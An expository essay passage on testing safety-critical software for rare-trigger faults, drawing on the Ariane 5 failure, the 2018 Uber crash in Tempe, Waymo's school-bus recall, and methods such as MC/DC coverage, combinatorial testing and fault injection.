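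The project first planned to include the real units in the tests. Engineers would have run each unit's complete software by feeding computed signals through a test connector in place of its gyroscope and accelerometer readings. The project dropped the plan in 1992 because it regarded the units as fully qualified by their own tests. The test electronics also could not match the precision that the navigation software needed, and the unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond while the simulator worked in steps of 6. A model could also imitate breakdowns that real equipment could not produce on demand. Lions and colleagues accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision carried a definite risk. They would have given up some accuracy to include the real unit in the simulation, since analysis and computer simulation could establish the precision separately.

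The weak point was relying on the unit's own tests. Those tests were rigorous about environmental conditions, but nobody had run the unit through the countdown and trajectory of Ariane 5, because the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of its specification. Lions and colleagues accept a simulator in place of equipment that cannot physically take part in a system test, once engineers have carefully checked that earlier tests covered everything the simulator leaves out. On Ariane 5, such a check would have found that the countdown and trajectory test was missing.

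The trigger was impossible on Ariane 4, whose trajectory could not produce so large a value, but it occurred on the first flight of Ariane 5. Simulations after the accident, using the unit's real software and the recorded trajectory, reproduced the whole chain of events. One simulated flight with that software in the loop would therefore probably have exposed the fault that all the flights with the stand-in missed. The inquiry said only that the failure "could have been detected" in the system simulations, but it believed that a ground test of the unit alone, with simulated acceleration signals, would have exposed the problem. It recommended, among other things, running closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as feasible and including trajectory data in every specification and test requirement.

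### The Uber crash and the disabled brakes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had equipped the car with a system that could detect pedestrians, warn the driver of a collision ahead, and brake if the driver did not react. This system switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records the reasons that Volvo and Uber gave for this. The two systems' radars worked on the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between the systems if both sent a braking command.

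Uber's software had its own emergency response, but delayed it. The software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision would take a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over during that time. Uber had added this "action suppression" because a false alarm might otherwise cause a violent manoeuvre. After the second, the car braked if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

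After the crash, Volvo simulated what its own system would have done. The table sets that simulation beside the data from Uber's car.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software in the crash | Volvo's system in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 2.5 | Classifies her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane | Warns the driver |
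| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | |
| 1.4 | | Begins emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | |

Volvo's system began to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the difference came from how the two systems responded. Volvo ran 20 variations on the pedestrian's speed and angle. In 17, the braking delayed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph, compared with 39 mph just before the actual impact.

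These results are somewhat optimistic. Volvo was assessing its own product, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 44 mph, and the pedestrian function was meant to work only up to 43 mph. Better evidence comes from a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, which used the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

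Switching off Volvo's braking system removed a protection that night and limited what the test programme could show. Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times, but no trip in autonomous mode could reveal how Volvo's brakes would behave alongside Uber's software, including the conflict between braking commands that worried the engineers. If Uber had planned to sell a car with both systems active, those trips would not have tested the combination. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo which system should have priority in which circumstances, and resumed testing in December 2018 with both switched on.

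Uber's own braking is an example of a missing responding component. The software recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but a pause made braking unavailable for one of those seconds. Even without the pause, the car could not have reached its maximum permitted deceleration of 7 metres per second squared in time, because the limit on how fast deceleration could change, 5 metres per second cubed, meant that the build-up took 1.4 seconds. Uber later removed the pause and raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which shortens the build-up to about a third of a second.

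During tests, Uber relied on the human operator to handle emergencies. The operator that night was looking down at a phone until about a second before impact. When an attentive operator braked for someone crossing the road, the trip ended safely but gave no direct evidence of what the car would have done alone. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, a situation the software was not designed to predict.

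Uber also replayed the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. That version identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the collision. The result supports Uber's changes to the software, but this version did not exist on the night of the crash. Since Volvo had simulated only its own system, neither simulation tested the two companies' braking systems together.

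### Waymo's school buses and the changed predictions

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while children might still have been crossing. Every component was in the car and switched on, but one of them had changed.

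Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, describes the mechanism. The software already had features to stop the car from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes register that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and would then move off to get out of the way.

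Here the prediction component produced the trigger, and the older make-way feature responded to it. The feature became dangerous around school buses because the information reaching it had changed. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the new version, and deploys it broadly in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is back in; Waymo's field monitoring picks up this first known case |
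| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations; the last is on 14 November |
| October | Engineers looking into a rise in such events identify the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an evaluation after a media report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the affected fleet |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
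| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |

After the fix, the software puts staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out ahead of getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo knew of no collisions that the earlier behaviour had caused.

This failure was common compared with the one in the swerve example. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's software had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week when the agency opened its evaluation. At that pace, the fleet would have driven about 18 million miles from mid-September to 17 November. It received twelve citations in that period, or one per 1.5 million miles, and the true failure rate must be higher because the first known case led to no citation. At the citation rate alone, driving 4.5 million miles with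 the new release in similar traffic would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one citable failure. Miles driven on earlier versions, however many, could not have helped much if the old predictions did not set off the feature beside a stopped school bus.

The qualification "in similar traffic" matters because a test drive in the weeks before 20 August would have fallen largely in the school holidays, when few school buses run. The new release and the new school year also arrived together, so a rise in incidents in September could reflect either, which makes Waymo's account harder to check from outside. Waymo's engineers could examine the software's decisions directly, which is much stronger evidence than the dates. Still, Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine illegal passes since May 2025, three months before the release. If any of the nine came before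 20 August, the new predictions cannot have caused it.

Waymo's report mentions "successful validation" of the November fix but does not describe how the company tested the August release that needed fixing. Those tests may not have included a long wait beside a loading school bus. If they did, the new predictions may have happened to be right in those scenes, or the car may have driven on without any automatic check marking it as wrong. Each possibility corresponds to a failure of a different one of the four conditions for detection, and the public account does not establish which one failed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, required Waymo to hand over every test, simulation and analysis related to the behaviour, and to describe every relevant design change since March 2020.

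### What happened after the fix

Waymo considered the November update sufficient and declined a request from the school district in Austin, Texas, to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The district had told NHTSA of five further incidents in November. Waymo was still installing the update until the 17th, so some of those incidents could have involved cars that did not yet have it.

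No such explanation is available for January 2026. By then the Austin school district had counted 23 illegal passes, and on 23 January the NTSB opened an investigation. The district was unusually well placed to count them because all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News, had carried cameras since 2024.

NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) points to a different cause for one of these incidents from the one in the recall. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then queried a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB is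 also examining an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route, and has not yet determined a probable cause for either.

In the 12 January incident, the wrong input came from a remote assistant several states away. A simulation with the exact version of the car's complete software would still have lacked the triggering component unless it also included the remote assistants, or a model of them that sometimes gave wrong input. NHTSA had allowed for this possibility in its December letter, where it defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" and asked what part remote assistance played in the decision to pass a bus.

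In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall remedy had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will also examine what caused the later incidents. Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

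The fact that most incidents came after the fix is only weak evidence that it failed, because the August version was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. A fix that halved the rate could still have been followed by most of the incidents. Judging the fix requires comparing the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after it. In its letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle. If the rate did not fall, the fix might not have worked, or it might have removed the fault in the recall report while other faults, such as mistaken answers from remote assistants, kept producing the same behaviour.

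### Whether integration and regression testing settle the matter

Software engineers have standard tests for these problems. Integration tests run the parts of a system together, which should catch a missing or disabled component. Regression tests repeat earlier tests after every change, which should catch a component that has changed. One might therefore object that including the component that produces the trigger takes only ordinary discipline and poses no special difficulty for rare-trigger failures.

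The problem is solvable, as the objection says. The rarity of a trigger did not force the developers into any of the omissions described here. But "integration test" covers many kinds of test, and the Ariane 5 project ran many integration tests. To catch the fault, a system test had to run the inertial unit's real software, feed it signals from Ariane 5's own trajectory, and continue through the first 40 seconds of flight. The real unit would have passed a test that used an Ariane 4 trajectory, and the stand-in did pass the project's tests on the Ariane 5 trajectory.

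The test of Uber's car needed both braking systems switched on, a person crossing away from a crosswalk, and no operator ready to step in. It could not be run on public roads, but it could be run on a track with a dummy, as Thatcham Research showed for the Volvo system alone. The test of Waymo's August release needed the new prediction software running while the car waited for a loading school bus, with other traffic placed so that the car might seem to be in the way. It also had to count any movement before the stop arm retracted as a failure, because there were no collisions and a check for collisions alone would have passed the car.

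Regression testing has a weakness when a component changes, because the old tests reflect the old system. Suppose the developers of the invented car replace the estimator that passes 0.5 once in a billion miles with one that does so once in 10 million. They rerun 10,000 simulated scenes, each a mile long and drawn from ordinary traffic. The chance that the new estimator passes 0.5 in at least one of them is 0.1%. The swerve routine is unchanged, and every scene ends as it did before. If the developers save time by rerunning only the tests for the part they edited, they will check the estimator's accuracy, which may well have improved, and never run the swerve routine.

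Replaying recorded drives can fail in a less obvious way. If the recording includes the old estimator's output, and the rest of the software reads that output instead of recalculating it, a replay meant to check the new estimator does not test it.

A more suitable regression test would compare how often each trigger fires in the old and new versions. Over the same 30 million simulated miles, the expected number of emergency swerves is 0.03 for the old estimator and 3 for the new one, so the test would most likely record none for the old version and two or three for the new. Nobody has to judge whether a swerve was correct, and the difference would point testers to a routine that no one had edited. An equivalent test at Waymo would have counted how often the make-way feature moved a car that had stopped for a school bus. In simulated traffic with enough loading buses, that count should have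 risen sharply with the August release. Waymo's recall report does not mention such a count.

The comparison still takes millions of miles when the trigger is as rare as the invented car's. Over 3 million miles, the new estimator has only a 26% chance of firing even once. The comparison also covers only the components that run in it, so comparing two versions of the car's software would not have revealed the wrong answer on 12 January, which came from a person.

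## What test coverage shows about code that never ran

By premise 1, a test reveals a fault only if the trigger occurs. Coverage tools can still help when it doesn't, because they record which code the tests ran. In the swerve example, the collision estimate will probably never pass 0.5 during a fleet's 3 million test miles. If the developers measure coverage over those miles, they will see that the emergency routine never ran. They still won't know that it lacks a lane check, but they will know that they are about to release an emergency manoeuvre that no test has exercised, and they can then test the routine on purpose or read its code.

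The warning appears only because the rare trigger in this example has its own code. Coverage gives no warning when a rare value passes through code that runs all the time. The number conversion that failed on Ariane 5 had run on every Ariane 4 flight, so a coverage tool would have counted it as tested.

### Statements, decisions and conditions

Coverage is a percentage whose meaning depends on what the tool counts. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) defines the measures that aviation uses. Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests ran at least once. Decision coverage, often called branch coverage, requires every decision, such as an "if", to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change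 the outcome on its own.

Suppose the developers of the invented car add the missing check, so the rule becomes "swerve if the risk is above 0.5 and the lane is free". The table compares this rule with two faulty versions. In one, a programmer typed "or" instead of "and". The other is the original rule, which doesn't check the lane.

| Risk above 0.5 | Lane free | Correct rule | "Or" instead of "and" | No lane check |
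|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |
| No | Yes | Stays | Swerves | Stays |
| Yes | No | Stays | Swerves | Swerves |
| No | No | Stays | Stays | Stays |

A single test with a high risk and a free lane runs every statement, and all three versions pass it. Adding a test with a low risk and a free lane completes decision coverage and exposes the version with the "or", but the version with no lane check still passes. MC/DC also requires a test with a high risk and an occupied lane to show that the lane condition affects the outcome, and this test exposes the missing check.

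Testing every combination would add only the bottom row here, but it would add many more tests for longer rules. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2^n for every combination. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination needs about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of some 20,000 logical expressions in five pieces of airborne equipment, two expressions had 36 or more conditions. Over 80% had only one condition, and for those MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage does.

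MC/DC applies only to conditions that are in the code. The original swerve routine has one condition, so two tests, one with a high estimate and one with a low estimate, achieve full MC/DC even if the lane is empty in both. To catch the missing lane check, testers need a written requirement that the car must not swerve into an occupied lane, and a test based on that requirement.

### What the aviation and automotive standards require

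DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, therefore starts from requirements. Developers write and run tests for each requirement, and only then measure how much of the code ran. The required coverage measure depends on how serious a failure would be. DO-178C keeps the scheme that Hayhurst and colleagues describe for its predecessor, DO-178B: statement coverage for levels A to C, decision coverage for levels A and B, and MC/DC for level A, where a failure could prevent safe flight and landing.

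Developers also have to account for any code that did not run. NASA's software engineering handbook lists four possible explanations:

| Why the code did not run | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| The code does something essential, but no requirement mentions it | Writes the requirement and tests for it |
| A requirement exists, but nobody wrote a test | Writes the test |
| The code is dead, meaning that nothing needs it | Removes it |
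| The code is deactivated, meaning that it is for another configuration | Shows that it cannot run by accident in this one |

This procedure would probably expose the fault in the swerve routine. The routine is neither dead nor deactivated, so the developers would have to write a requirement or a test for it. A requirement for an emergency swerve is difficult to write without considering what might be beside the car. But a developer could still write "swerve right when the risk exceeds 0.5", test exactly that, and close the coverage gap without fixing the fault.

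The automotive standard ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, is less strict. It grades safety functions from A, the least demanding, to D. It highly recommends statement coverage for grades A and B, branch coverage for B to D, and MC/DC for D. A developer whose coverage is too low can add tests or explain why the gap is acceptable.

Driving software outside such a regime can have very large gaps in test coverage. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software*, ran all the developers' own unit tests for Autoware, the open-source driving system. (A unit test checks a single function or small piece of code.) Only 40 of the 103 packages they counted had any tests, and the tests ran 17.7% of the lines. One branch that never ran, in the software that estimates the vehicle's movement, reports an error if messages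 from the motion sensor arrive too late. Measuring coverage let the researchers find this untested response to an unusual condition without any message having to be late. Simulation and road tests run much more of the code than unit tests do, so the figure does not show that 82% of Autoware is untested.

### Testing combinations of circumstances

Code coverage describes tests after they have run, whereas in combinatorial testing, testers decide beforehand which combinations of circumstances to include. The case for combinatorial testing rests largely on work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors were enough to cause most of the software failures studied, that progressively fewer needed three or more, and that all or nearly all involved six or fewer. A two-factor failure might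 occur only when an altitude reading is zero and a volume is below 2.2.

If every failure depends on at most t factors, testers can trigger all of them by covering every combination of t factor values, provided they have listed the right factors and values. Each test includes many combinations, so they don't need a separate test for each one. A set of tests that covers all the combinations in this way is called a covering array.

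Take five yes-or-no circumstances: an emergency ahead, a cyclist in the cycle lane, a wet road, darkness and a junction. They have 2^5 = 32 combinations in all. There are ten ways to choose two of the five and four possible settings for each pair, which makes 40 paired settings. Each test includes ten of these, and six tests can cover all 40:

| Test | Emergency | Cyclist | Wet | Dark | Junction |
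|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tests 3 and 4 stage an emergency beside an occupied cycle lane, which the invented car meets once in 200 million miles of ordinary driving. The testers only had to list emergencies and cyclists and be able to stage both, without suspecting that the combination was dangerous. This is a problem for premise 3, that testers cannot deliberately produce a trigger they do not know about.

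If the fault also needed darkness, these six tests would miss it, because tests 3 and 4 both take place in daylight. Covering every setting of any three circumstances takes ten tests. Covering only pairs saves more tests as the list of circumstances grows. For ten yes-or-no circumstances, six tests still cover every pair, while covering every combination takes 1,024.

Adding possible values for each factor increases the number of tests much more than adding factors does. According to NIST, the number of tests grows in proportion to v^t log n, where n is the number of factors, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number of factors in each combination. NIST has built test sets for more than 2,000 factors, but recommends using fewer than about ten values for each. With ten values per factor, covering every combination of six factors takes at least a million tests.

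It is harder to judge how far to trust the limit of six. An older NIST page calls the data "certainly not conclusive" and draws on six studies, one of which used errors that researchers had planted. In LogiGear Magazine's interview *D. Richard Kuhn*, Kuhn, who led much of the work, points out that failures with more than six factors may exist even though none have been seen. The evidence also includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported. A failure that needs eight conditions will usually be rarer than one that needs two, so it is less likely to be in the records. The rule is a good reason to test combinations, but a weak basis for claiming that no rare trigger remains. Testing pairs alone is a weaker basis still, since it could identify anywhere from 50% to 97% of faults in investigations cited by LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing*.

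Code coverage is a useful check on the testers' list. NIST advises that if a covering array leaves many branches of the code unrun, the testers should revise the values they listed or cover larger combinations. If the testers of the invented car had listed "light traffic" and "heavy traffic" but no emergency, they could have covered every pair on their list, and code coverage would still have shown that the swerve routine never ran.

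### Lists of driving situations

For a whole vehicle, testers often measure scenario coverage, the share of listed driving situations that the tests included. ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, applies to hazards that arise without a malfunction, for instance because the specification overlooked a situation. A missing lane check in the swerve routine falls under ISO 26262 if the specification called for it and a programmer forgot it, but under ISO 21448 if the specification never mentioned the cycle lane.

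ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Reduce the risk and test the result | Confirm that the car behaves safely |
| Unknown | Search for these and make them known | No action needed |

Scenario coverage is the percentage of known scenarios that have been tested, so a score of 100% doesn't measure how many unknown hazardous scenarios remain. An emergency beside an occupied cycle lane, for example, is an unknown hazardous scenario until someone identifies it.

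In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan tested Autoware in simulation on 14 driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or turning left across traffic. For the cut-in test, they took 11,701 real cut-ins from recorded traffic and graded the possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out cases that were trivial or impossible to survive and sampled the riskiest of the rest most densely, which produced a list of 36 cases. The software ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failure.

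Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests, including the cut-in test. It collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossed away from a crosswalk. Testing ordinary situations can therefore reveal serious faults quickly, at least in software less mature than a commercial robotaxi's.

The list represents crash types that made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. Covering those types is much easier than covering the same share of the ways crashes happen. A test in which another car drifts into the lane counts as a sideswipe test, but it would not show what the invented car does to a cyclist on its right. The tests also assumed daylight, sunny or cloudy weather and a 30 mph speed limit.

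In Part I of the same work, Liu and colleagues generalise from a few dozen cases to a whole skill by assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass others with similar speeds and distances. For riskier cases, they apply this assumption over a smaller range. The assumption is reasonable for braking, where a slightly shorter gap calls for slightly harder braking. Like extrapolation from near misses, it fails for the swerve routine, which does nothing until the estimate passes 0.5.

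The second part of the assessment simulates whole trips in traffic where dangerous behaviour is more common than usual. These simulations revealed that Autoware could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. The developers then fixed the problem. Merging into a roundabout was already one of the 14 listed skills, so listing a situation does not ensure that its tests will expose every fault.

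There is little direct evidence on whether choosing tests by situation coverage finds more faults than choosing them at random. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, planted faults in a simple simulated car and found that situation coverage did only very slightly better than random selection. They expect it to help more with complex, mature software, but their experiment did not test this. The expectation is plausible, since random tests find the easy faults in simple software anyway.

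### How a test can reach 100% and miss the fault

A coverage tool can count only the code it is given. If the tested build leaves out the estimator, the total leaves out its lines too, and tests of the remaining code can still reach 100%. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release check that passed based on tests that had never run. None of the tools it surveys confirms that the count includes every item that matters. The tedious but simple remedy is to compare the list of components in the coverage results with the list in the release.

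Stubs cause a similar problem. If testers connect the swerve routine to a stub that returns a risk of 0.7, the coverage tool will mark every line of the routine as covered, even though it has never run with the real estimator.

Some faults depend on exact values. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li, Sifakis and colleagues worked out which test cases would be most critical and used them to find accidents, software failures and traffic violations in four open-source autopilots. The situations depended on finely tuned speeds and positions, which random simulation would seldom produce. A covering array with "slow" and "fast" as its speed values would probably miss many of them too.

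Timing faults are even harder to detect. Suppose the repaired swerve routine checks the lane using a camera result that can be 0.3 seconds old. A cyclist riding at 6 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time, and could enter the car's path after the last image showed it empty. Tests with an empty lane and with a cyclist squarely in it would give the rule full MC/DC, and the car would pass them all.

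The machine runs the compiler's translation of the source code, which may contain branches that the programmer never wrote. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every statement of well-written source code might cover 75% or less of the translated statements. For level A software, DO-178C requires developers to verify code that the compiler has added. Coverage is also a weaker measure for learned components, because a neural network typically runs the same lines of code for every input, so almost any test covers them all.

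### Whether higher coverage means finding more faults

For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the existing tests of five large Java programs and measured how many mutants (altered copies of the program) each set caught. Sets with higher coverage generally caught more, but they also contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was low to moderate. More demanding measures of coverage predicted the number caught no better than statement coverage did. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but should not be a target.

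Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, object to comparing test sets of a fixed size in this way. In one program, 23 of 6,068 tests exposed a particular fault, so a random tenth of the tests would include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. When nearly every set finds the fault, no measure can correlate strongly with finding it. Chen and colleagues instead picked tests one at a time, keeping each one that increased coverage, and repeated this for 231 real faults. These sets found more faults than random sets of the same size. Coverage is therefore a good guide to which test to add next, though it may still be a poor guide to when to stop.

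Neither study provides much evidence about rare triggers, because of how each chose its faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes excluded any mutant that a program's full set of tests missed, assuming that it behaved exactly like the original. In one program this removed 35% of the mutants, possibly including the hardest to catch. Chen and colleagues could use only faults that at least one available test exposed.

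Faults that survive until release are more relevant. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises a study by Kochhar and colleagues of 100 open-source Java projects, which found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. This evidence is also imperfect, because a popular project has more users to find and report its bugs.

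Automatic test writing has made high coverage easy to achieve. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), tests written by language models covered nearly 100% of lines, but the share of mutants they caught varied widely and barely correlated with line coverage (r = 0.11). In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code, each in a faulty and a corrected version. Coverage helped show which models wrote better tests for catching later mistakes when the models worked from correct code, but it was unreliable when the code might already contain the fault.

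The second case matters most for the swerve routine. A model or a person who reads the routine and writes tests to match it may well conclude that the car is supposed to swerve whenever the risk exceeds 0.5. The tests would cover every line and all pass. Aviation insists on deriving tests from requirements partly to guard against this.

For driving software, code coverage also stops rising long before tests stop producing failures. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a tool that keeps altering simulated traffic to provoke driving mistakes. In a six-hour test of Autoware, coverage quickly levelled off at about 32%, partly because the remaining code included displays and unused modules. After that, the car still collided with things and broke speed limits while running code that earlier tests had already covered.

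## Setting the trigger by hand: component tests and fault injection

Premise 3 is that testers cannot deliberately produce a trigger they do not know about. However, many triggers are values inside the software that a tester can set by hand. In the swerve example, the tester runs the car in simulation, replaces the estimator's output with 0.6 and watches what the car does. The emergency routine then starts in every run instead of once in 10 million miles.

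Suppose the tester puts a cyclist in the lane in one run out of twenty, as in real traffic, and looks only for collisions. The chance of n runs without a collision is 0.95^n, which falls below 5% at 59 runs. On the road, the same 95% chance of seeing a collision took about 600 million miles. The trigger arises about 60 times in that distance, so both tests contain about the same number of emergency swerves. The rest of the driving provides no evidence about the swerve routine, because the routine isn't running then.

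### Why rarity can make testing cheaper

For a component that seldom acts, testers can count demands instead of miles. A demand is an occasion on which the component has to act, here an estimate above 0.5. The failure rate that a developer can accept per demand follows from the target per mile:

failures allowed per demand = failures allowed per mile ÷ demands per mile

Suppose the target is one harmful swerve per 10 billion miles, a fiftieth of the invented car's rate. With one demand per 10 million miles, the routine can fail in at most 1 in 1,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 3,000 demands without a failure support that claim with 95% confidence. Supporting it by driving would take 30 billion miles. If the trigger were ten times rarer, the routine could fail in 1 in 100 demands and still meet the target, so 300 demands would be enough, although the road test would still take 30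 billion miles.

Butler and Finelli, who ruled out this kind of testing for fast life-critical software, also calculated how their conclusion changes for slower systems. They kept the requirement of a 10^−9 chance of failure in ten hours and assumed each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system has to act | Expected test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
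| Once a second | 114,000 years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They did not find this very encouraging. Testers cannot slow down a flight-control system that takes ten inputs a second. Slower systems tend to need more time for each input, and checking the answers takes time too.

The invented car's software as a whole is a fast system, but its emergency routine is a slow one, acting about once in 38 years of continuous driving. Each test of the routine would take far longer than a tenth of a second. In *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), one simulated driving scenario took about 176 seconds on average to run and process. At that pace, 3,000 demands would take about six days on one computer.

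The calculation assumes that injected demands resemble real ones in every respect that matters. Suppose a tenth of real demands happen on ice, where the swerve always ends in a crash, and none of the injected demands includes ice. All 3,000 runs could pass even though the routine fails in 1 real demand out of 10, a hundred times the allowed rate. Getting the mix of conditions right is hard because the trigger is rare, and a fleet that has met it three times has only three examples to copy. The mix matters less when the tester only wants to find faults, because every run can then include ice or a cyclist.

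### How fault injection works

Setting the estimate to 0.6 is a simple case of fault injection. In general, the tester chooses what value to write, where in the system to write it, when, and for how long. The tester then runs the system, confirms that the value arrived, and judges the resulting behaviour.

The place where a fault is injected determines which parts of the system the test exercises. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tests a safety layer that is meant to catch a learned driving agent's mistakes. The researchers recorded the agent's actions on a clear road and replayed them on a road with obstacles, so the car drove as if the agent had missed the obstacles. Every version of the safety layer faced the same mistake. The researchers deliberately left out how the agent might come to miss an obstacle, so their test measures how the safety layer responds to such a mistake, not how often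 one occurs.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) injected errors one stage earlier, between perception and control. A simulated car had to cross a junction through a stream of five vehicles that had right of way. The researchers deleted vehicles from the car's picture of the traffic, added phantom ones, shifted their positions or delayed the information. They compared 9,661 runs with these errors to 8,695 without them. The errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision (the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without). Deleting vehicles multiplied the odds by 5.2, and adding phantom ones multiplied them by 2.2.

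The effect on collisions depended heavily on how often errors were injected. Collisions did not rise significantly at an injection probability of 1% or 5%, but at 50% the odds of a collision were 8.5 times as high. In half of the experimental conditions, the software made one random draw at the start of each run to determine whether to inject anything, so at 1% about 99 in 100 of those runs contained no injected error. Fault injection is supposed to make rare errors common enough to test, and a low injection probability makes them rare again.

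Timing also matters, since an estimate of 0.6 written in while the car is parked would reveal very little. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes injecting faulty high-level commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint or cross a restricted area. The researchers injected them near points where the vehicle had to choose a route, to test whether a monitor would detect the problem in time for the vehicle to recover.

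Some faults appear only on the computer that the car will carry. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs on that computer in a simulated world. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) used such a setup to delay camera images, misalign sensors and flip single bits in the processor. A driving system made of separate modules completed 97% of its overtaking manoeuvres when 1% of camera frames were lost, but only 55% when 10% were lost. On sharp bends, the same loss of frames reduced its success only from 100% to 89%, so a tester who tried only bends would have underestimated the effect of lost frames.

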